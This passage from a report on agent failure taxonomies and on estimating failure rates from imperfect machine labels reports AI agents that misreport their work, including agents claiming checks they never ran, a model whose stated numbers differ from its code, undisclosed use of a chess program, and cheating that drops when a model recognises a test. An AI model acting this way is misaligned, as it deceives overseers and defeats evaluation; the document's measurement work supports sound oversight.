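Another model matched AdaMAST's codes to TRAIL's categories and found a clean counterpart for 28 of the 29. Some of the matches look doubtful. For example, the model placed "Tracker_Incorrect_Tag_Configuration", which sounds like a fault in how a tracking component is set up, under "Incorrect Problem Identification". A person who knew the system might have put it elsewhere.

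### Does every system need its own taxonomy?

Cemri and colleagues built taxonomies for six kinds of task and found little overlap between them. The average Jaccard similarity between two taxonomies was 0.14, the same as for two lists of 16 codes that share four. The researchers conclude that a fixed checklist will miss most of a particular system's failures.

That conclusion is plausible, but 0.14 exaggerates the differences. AdaMAST reserves one of its three headings for failures specific to the task and another for failures specific to a role, so its design produces codes that are unlikely to recur across taxonomies. "Physical_Law_Violation", for example, applies to science questions but not to a simulated marketplace. When the researchers reduced the taxonomies to a fixed set of general failures, such as looping and ignoring a required format, the average similarity rose to 0.50.

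To interpret 0.14, we'd also need to know how much two taxonomies overlap when the pipeline runs twice on the same kind of task. If those two taxonomies shared only a fifth of their codes, most of the difference between tasks could come from the pipeline's choice of names and level of detail.

The practical benefit of a tailored list also seems modest. Cemri and colleagues had a software-repair agent pause to check its recent work against a list of failures. It solved 35 of 50 tasks with AdaMAST's list and 34 with MAST's fixed list, compared with 30 when it reflected freely without a list and 25 when it did not reflect. In another experiment, a model used failure codes to choose the best of five attempts at command-line tasks. On attempts from one agent system, its accuracy was 74.2% with codes written for olympiad mathematics and 73.0% with codes written for the command-line tasks. The selection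 method also used general features of the runs, which may explain why using the mathematics codes did not lower accuracy.

A universal taxonomy can still be useful for its broad categories. The company could share the category "misreports its own work" with other developers and compare results for it, while keeping its own codes for particular kinds of false report. It would need to state where each code fits in the shared category, and coders would have to check that the category's boundary meant the same thing for different agents.

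### People and models working together

Some researchers let models propose codes and have people decide what to keep. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* to build DEFT, a taxonomy for agents that search the web and write long reports. Five models from different companies did the open coding, starting from example concepts taken from MAST and another earlier study.

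The models produced very different numbers of codes. From one group of records, Grok 4 generated 29 and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated 477. The pipeline merged codes with similar meanings and discarded infrequent ones, which left 51. Three experts then helped refine these into 14 categories over three rounds, discussing their disagreements for about five hours after each. Discarding infrequent codes makes the list manageable, but it can remove the rare failures that a developer most needs to know about.

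The five coders weren't fully independent, because each also received a failure report that a model had written about the run. Zhang and colleagues publish one such report, on an agent that had reviewed plugins for the note-taking program Obsidian. The model labeled a core plugin called Bases as the agent's invention, but Obsidian did introduce a core plugin with that name in 2025. It also labeled events dated July 2025 "entirely false future events", although some of the coding models came out after that month. A model with out-of-date knowledge can mistake a correct statement for a fabrication, and five coders who read the same report may repeat the mistake.

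DEFT does include a failure much like the engineer's, so the problem isn't limited to coding agents. An agent asked to review original research papers said it had cross-verified all its references, but some of the links didn't work and some of the papers were of a type the user had excluded. Zhang and colleagues classify this as "verification mechanism failure".

To check for saturation, they coded 36 more records from two agents they hadn't used to build the taxonomy and found no new categories. Even if those records were a random sample and the coders missed nothing, a new kind of failure could still affect up to about 8% of such records.

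Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave people more control in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*. They studied messages between schoolteachers and an AI platform, and people and models applied the resulting codebook in the blind comparison described earlier. A model first labelled 256 short exchanges, and two researchers reviewed the results. The model then labelled another 9,352 exchanges with fewer constraints, and the researchers reviewed a random 1,000 of its outputs and decided which labels to merge. Finally, the model applied the draft codebook to 11,539 exchanges and could answer "Other" when nothing fitted. The researchers read every "Other" answer, which led them to add contexts such as homeschooling.

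Three trained people then applied the resulting 67 codes to 2,560 new messages and found they needed five more, for culturally responsive teaching, foreign-language skills, classroom management, school events and school district finance. Liu and colleagues conclude that people found gaps the models had missed in a much larger collection.

The models didn't necessarily cause all five gaps. The new messages came from a later period, and teachers' use of the platform had changed. The early prompts also asked mostly about subjects and teaching methods, which may explain why budget planning was missed. Codebooks made entirely by people grow too, as the Ghanaian one did when it gained five codes from the Nigerian interviews. Liu and colleagues would have needed a human-made codebook for the same messages to show that the models caused the gaps.

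Shreya Shankar's Error Discovery, the tool that Husain describes for rechecking earlier records, instead has a person read and annotate transcripts, so a human makes the initial judgement that something went wrong. An AI agent then turns the annotations into a taxonomy and chooses what the reviewer should read next.

The agent may keep choosing transcripts that resemble known failures, so the reviewer should also read some random ones each day before seeing the agent's suggestions for them. Husain's description doesn't include a trial, so it's unclear whether the approach produces better taxonomies than an automated pipeline.

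### The case against using AI for interpretation

Many qualitative researchers object to handing analysis to a model even if its categories look good. The open letter *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) argues that approaches such as reflexive thematic analysis need a human researcher who can reflect on their own position. The letter represents 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries. Glessmer (2026) summarises its three reasons for rejecting generative AI: the technology can't make meaning, qualitative research should be done by people, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content.

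Others share some of these concerns but reject a complete ban. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, distinguishes AI-led analysis from research in which people remain in charge, and proposes that the debate focus on who has authority over the conclusions. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, worry that rejecting the technology will stop methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI covers many models, some of which researchers can configure, and argue that such models can support reflexive work.

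The letter's main objection doesn't apply to much of a failure taxonomy. For example, whether an agent ran a relevant test after its last edit is mostly a question of fact, and a model can help answer it without understanding what testing means to anyone. The objection is stronger for the theory that AutoTraceGT writes at the end. On WebShop, the theory's core category was "ritualized non-diagnostic search", roughly meaning that the agent kept searching without learning from the results.

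Lu and colleagues say that this theory agrees with an earlier expert account, in which early mistakes spread through the rest of a run. The two accounts are compatible but different. An agent that misreads a date at the start can respond sensibly to every later result and still fail because of the date. A person should decide whether the accounts describe the same mechanism and be prepared to defend that interpretation.

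The letter's third reason applies to factual coding as much as to interpretation. Better agreement scores don't resolve it, but a company can use less computing by running only one model over each transcript when one is enough.

### What a fair test would involve

Liu and colleagues came closest to a fair test, because trained people applied the codebook to new messages. The company could go further by comparing a machine-made codebook with a human-made one. It would first set aside 300 random transcripts. Two experts would build one codebook from the remaining transcripts, and a pipeline would build the other from the same ones. An editor would put both in the same format and remove any sign of who or what wrote them.

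Four people who had not worked on either codebook would code the transcripts in two pairs. One pair would apply the human codebook to the first 150 transcripts and the machine codebook to the other 150. The second pair would do the reverse, so that neither codebook would benefit if one pair were more careful. Each person would work alone and label any failure that didn't fit a category "other".

The company could then compare the codebooks on agreement for each code and on how many failures ended up under "other". An engineer who didn't know which codebook the labels came from could also read several runs with the same label and decide whether they needed the same repair. This check matters because a codebook with a few very broad categories could have high agreement and few failures under "other".

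A second pair of experts should build another codebook from the same development transcripts, without seeing the first. The overlap between the two human codebooks would be the baseline that the AutoTraceGT comparison lacked.

The company could also plant a known failure in a small set of transcripts, without telling any of the analysts, to check whether the pipeline finds it. For example, it could alter 5% of the development transcripts so that the agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass. If the pipeline labels those runs "edits the wrong file", it has detected the edit but not the failure.

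## How can failure rates be estimated from imperfect labels?

The company's annotator can label all 10,000 runs, but it makes mistakes, so the share of runs it flags isn't the failure rate. For a rare failure, the two numbers can be far apart.

### Small error rates and rare failures

Suppose the agent reports a failed check as passed in 1% of runs, or 100 of the 10,000. The annotator finds 77% of these (its recall) and wrongly flags 3% of the other runs (its false-positive rate):

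| | Runs with the failure | Runs without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 297 | 374 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 9,603 | 9,626 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The annotator flags 3.7% of runs, almost four times the true rate, and about four in five of those flags are false. Cemri and colleagues' annotator for MAST had similar error rates, but 83% of its flags were correct because real failures were far more common in the runs used to test it.

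False flags also hide improvement. If a repair halved failures to 50, the annotator would still flag about 337 runs, a drop of only 10%.

In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI used a language-model monitor to find runs in which agents cheated. The institute refined the monitor to reduce false positives and tested it on cheating that people had already identified. It calls the resulting rates lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. But the rates are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it wrongly flags. The company's annotator, for example, misses 23 failures and still greatly overstates the rate.

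Counts from NIST, the US standards agency, are safer to treat as minimums because people reviewed every case of successful cheating it reported. NIST still describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows how often the annotator errs, it can work backwards from the flagged share. Let *p* be the true failure rate, *s* the recall and *c* the specificity, which is the share of clean runs that the annotator leaves unflagged (here 97%). The flagged share is then

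*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

With the company's numbers, that is 0.0074 / 0.74, or 1%.

The company has to estimate *s* and *c* from runs that both people and the annotator have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls these runs the calibration dataset. It points out that evaluations typically report the uncorrected machine rate with no confidence interval.

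For a rare failure, the interval can be very wide because the estimate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the annotator wrongly flags 15 of 500 clean runs, a false-positive rate of 3% with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the true rate were 2%, the corrected failure rate would be 2.3%. If it were 4%, the formula would give a negative number. Errors in estimating recall matter much less here, since a recall of 60% would give a failure rate of 1.3% and a recall of 90% would give 0.9%.

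The calibration runs also have to resemble the rest. If the company fills the set with unusually obvious failures, it will overestimate recall.

### Correcting with a random audit

A random audit avoids having to estimate recall and specificity separately. People label a random sample of runs, and the company adds the average difference between the human and machine labels to the machine's overall rate:

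*p̂* = *M* + (1/*n*) Σ (*hᵢ* − *mᵢ*).

Here *M* is the share of all 10,000 runs that the annotator flags and *n* is the number of audited runs. For each audited run, *hᵢ* is 1 if people find the failure and *mᵢ* is 1 if the annotator flags it. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

Suppose people find the failure in 5 of 500 audited runs (1.0%) and the annotator flags 18 (3.6%). The estimate is

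3.7% + (1.0% − 3.6%) = 1.1%.

The margin of error depends on how often people's labels differ from the annotator's. If both mark the same four runs as failures, people mark one other run, and the annotator marks 14 others, the margin is about 1.5 points, so the estimate is barely more precise than "under 3%".

The company would have gotten a better estimate from the human labels alone, which give 1.0% with a margin of about 0.9 points. Each disagreement between people and the annotator adds noise to the correction, and there are 15 disagreements but only five failures. As a rough rule, this formula improves on the human labels only if there are fewer disagreements than runs with the failure.

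The company can reduce the noise by giving the machine labels less weight. If it multiplies both *M* and every *mᵢ* by 0.22, the best weight for these numbers, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. Confidence-driven inference, one of the methods tested in *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), learns such a weight from the data.

They also tested design-based supervised learning, which allows some runs a higher chance of audit than others. It replaces each label with

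*mᵢ* + (*Rᵢ*/π*ᵢ*)(*hᵢ* − *mᵢ*),

where *Rᵢ* is 1 if people audited the run and π*ᵢ* is the chance that they would. The average of these values is the estimated failure rate. In a random audit of 500 runs out of 10,000, each disagreement counts 20 times, and the result is the same as before. The method remains valid however biased the annotator is, provided that every run had a known chance of audit well above zero.

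That condition rules out auditing only the runs on which the annotator is least confident. Confidence-driven inference samples more heavily from runs where it predicts an annotation error, and mixes in 10% uniform random sampling.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged runs separately

A random audit of 500 runs contains only about 19 flagged ones, although most of the failures are among them. The company could instead draw 125 runs from the 374 flagged and 375 from the 9,626 unflagged. Suppose people confirm 26 of the flagged runs (20.8%) and find one failure among the unflagged ones (0.27%). Weighting each group by its size gives

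0.037 × 20.8% + 0.963 × 0.27% = 1.0%.

The margin is now about 0.6 points, for the same amount of reading. But this margin depends on the single failure that people found in the unflagged group. One failure in 375 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% in that group, which would put the overall rate at about 2.2%. The company should report that upper limit along with the margin.

Dividing the unflagged runs further can reduce this uncertainty. The agent can't report a failed check as passed unless a check failed, so a script could pick out the runs whose last relevant check failed. If only 900 unflagged runs met that condition, all 375 audited runs could come from them, and the margin would fall to about 0.3 points. This assumes the script finds every failed check.

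Auditing only the flagged runs would be quicker, but it would leave out the failures that the annotator missed, giving a rate of about 0.8% here.

### When the auditors are wrong

All these audits estimate the share of runs that the auditors would have marked if they had read everything. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are real failures, and the auditors catch 80% of them but also wrongly mark 0.5% of clean runs. If they read every run, they would mark about 80 real failures and 50 clean runs, so the audit would estimate a failure rate of about 1.3%. A larger audit would narrow the interval around that estimate without correcting the error.

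An agent's own account can mislead an auditor who reads quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a grader that had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming them, peralice thought the grader had bugs, because the model seemed honest. On a closer read, peralice found that the numbers the model said its solutions used were slightly different from the ones in its code. An audit based on the skim would have wrongly relabeled true flags as false alarms.

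The company can measure the auditors' errors by having a second person, who hasn't seen the earlier labels, reread every run the auditors marked as a failure and a random sample of the runs they called clean.

### How the choice of annotator changes conclusions

Researchers often use machine labels to compare groups, such as two versions of an agent. Baumann and colleagues studied how often such comparisons give different results with machine labels than with human ones. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

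They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, for example that UK Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each one once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. GPT-4o's labels showed a statistically significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels didn't. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

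The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have given an error rate of 53%. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% on average.

On one task, half of the conclusions drawn from some labels were wrong, even though those labels had a high F1 score of 0.93. An annotator that makes few mistakes can still distort a comparison if most of them fall in one of the groups being compared.

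Researchers could usually get the answer they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Yet prompt style, meaning whether a prompt included examples or detailed definitions, accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. No style was reliably better, but a change in wording could still determine whether a close result was significant.

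The error rates partly reflect the study's design. If the human labels gave p = 0.049 and the machine labels p = 0.051, that counted as an error, and errors were most common near the usual threshold of 0.05. The models tested are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the tasks were easier than real ones.

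Baumann and colleagues' results on statistical corrections agree with the audit arithmetic. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, about 10% of tests found a difference where none existed. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction raised that rate to 30% to 40%. The corrections brought it down to the expected level, but they raised the miss rate for real differences by up to 60 percentage points.

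The company should therefore choose its model and prompt before comparing two versions of its agent. If it tries several prompts, it should publish the results from all of them, as Baumann and colleagues recommend.

### Repeated runs are not independent

Most formulas for margins of error assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task often fail for the same reason.

If the company runs each task *k* times, and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the variance of its estimate grows by a factor of

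1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

Suppose a company runs 50 tasks ten times each and finds the failure in 6% of the 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be 2.1 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, the variance is 3.7 times as large, so the 500 runs are equivalent to about 135 independent runs and the margin is 4.0 points. Running each task 100 times would increase the equivalent number of independent runs only to about 163. Adding tasks would reduce the margin much more.

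A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tasks instead of single runs, accounts for this without a formula. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) used this method with code repositories as the clusters. It compared 1,196 AI agent failures reported in 229 public repositories with 397 described in academic papers. Failures from the same repository may resemble one another, and the largest repository supplied 8.9% of the total.

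They found that 77.3% of the repository failures, but only 30.7% of those in papers, occurred while the agent was carrying out and refining its work. The intervals for this gap, and for the gap in failures to execute actions correctly, were:

| Gap between repositories and papers | Size, in points | 95% interval, treating records as independent | 95% interval, resampling whole repositories and papers |
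|---|---|---|---|
| Failures while carrying out the work | 46.6 | 39.4 to 53.2 | 39.1 to 53.6 |
| Failures in executing actions | 48.1 | 41.3 to 54.1 | 40.7 to 55.9 |

Clustering made little difference here, probably because the median repository supplied only three failures. Repeated runs of one task may be much more alike than failures from one repository. The clustered intervals can't correct for what people choose to report. Li and colleagues warn that their figures describe two public collections and aren't estimates of how often deployed agents fail.

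Clustering matters only when the company wants to generalise to other tasks. If it cares only about these 50 tasks, extra runs of each one do make the estimate more precise.

### Comparing models

An annotator that errs at different rates for different agents can even reverse their ranking. In this example, its recall is 77% for both agents, but it wrongly flags more of agent B's clean runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
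|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Share of runs flagged | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Corrected with a shared false-positive rate of 2% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Corrected with each agent's own rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The raw labels make B look worse, although A fails twice as often. Correcting both with the average false-positive rate keeps the ranking wrong and widens the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators not to share calibration data between models unless they can justify it. It adds that even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are nearly tied.

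As a check, the paper recommends comparing *J* between models, where *J* is recall plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the first correction. A clear difference in *J* is a reason not to share calibration between models, but equal values don't make sharing safe. For example, an annotator with 80% recall and 95% specificity for one agent, and 76% and 99% for another, has a *J* of 0.75 for both. If both agents failed in 1% of runs, the annotator would flag 5.8% of the first agent's runs and 1.8% of the second's. The paper also calls for reporting recall and specificity separately, which would reveal the difference.

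Auditing each agent separately takes a lot of reviewing. If the company audited 500 runs from each agent, split between flagged and unflagged runs as before, the margin of error on the difference between A and B would be about 0.9 points, barely small enough to detect the real difference of one point.

### Reading a public ranking

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest, at 62.8%. To interpret these rates, a reader needs to know:

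- how the score combines results from different scenarios
- how many separate tasks and runs it covers, and whether its interval allows for similar ones
- how often the grader misses cheating or flags honest runs, for each model
- what counts as cheating, and what the instructions told the agent
- whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test

The score is the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, averaged over 25 scenarios, so each scenario can add at most four percentage points. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, which a model could reach by cheating mostly in one scenario or occasionally in many. The difference matters to a company whose work resembles one of the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a score of 62.8% as a share of scenarios, but a model that cheated in half of its runs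 of every scenario would score 50%, even though it cheated in all of the scenarios.

Faisal reports that the 25 scenarios share 11 environments, that each variant of a scenario ran five times, and that the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, just outside that interval, but this doesn't establish that Neon cheats more than Opus 5.5, because Neon's score is uncertain too. Comparing them requires an interval for the difference between their scores, which an analyst could get by resampling whole environments and recalculating both scores each time. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance.

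Grader errors matter most for the models with the lowest scores. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, those errors alone could account for Astra's score of 0.8%, but they would barely change a score of 62.8%.

The wording of a task can decide whether a run counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was told that its ability to play chess was being tested. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that instructed the model to rely on its own thinking, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. The failure to disclose is worrying under either wording, but the 100% cheating rate depends on whether "ability" includes tools. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't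 judge how clear each item's rules were.

Models may also differ in how they respond to signs of a test. In one environment designed to tempt agents into cheating, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line therefore doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 points. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single environment.

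Measured failure rates also depend on how well a test brings out each model's weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that a low rate in its own audits may partly mean that the researchers didn't find the setup most likely to make that model fail. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on the benchmark that peralice helped build, Opus 5.5 cheated in roughly 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in roughly 10%.
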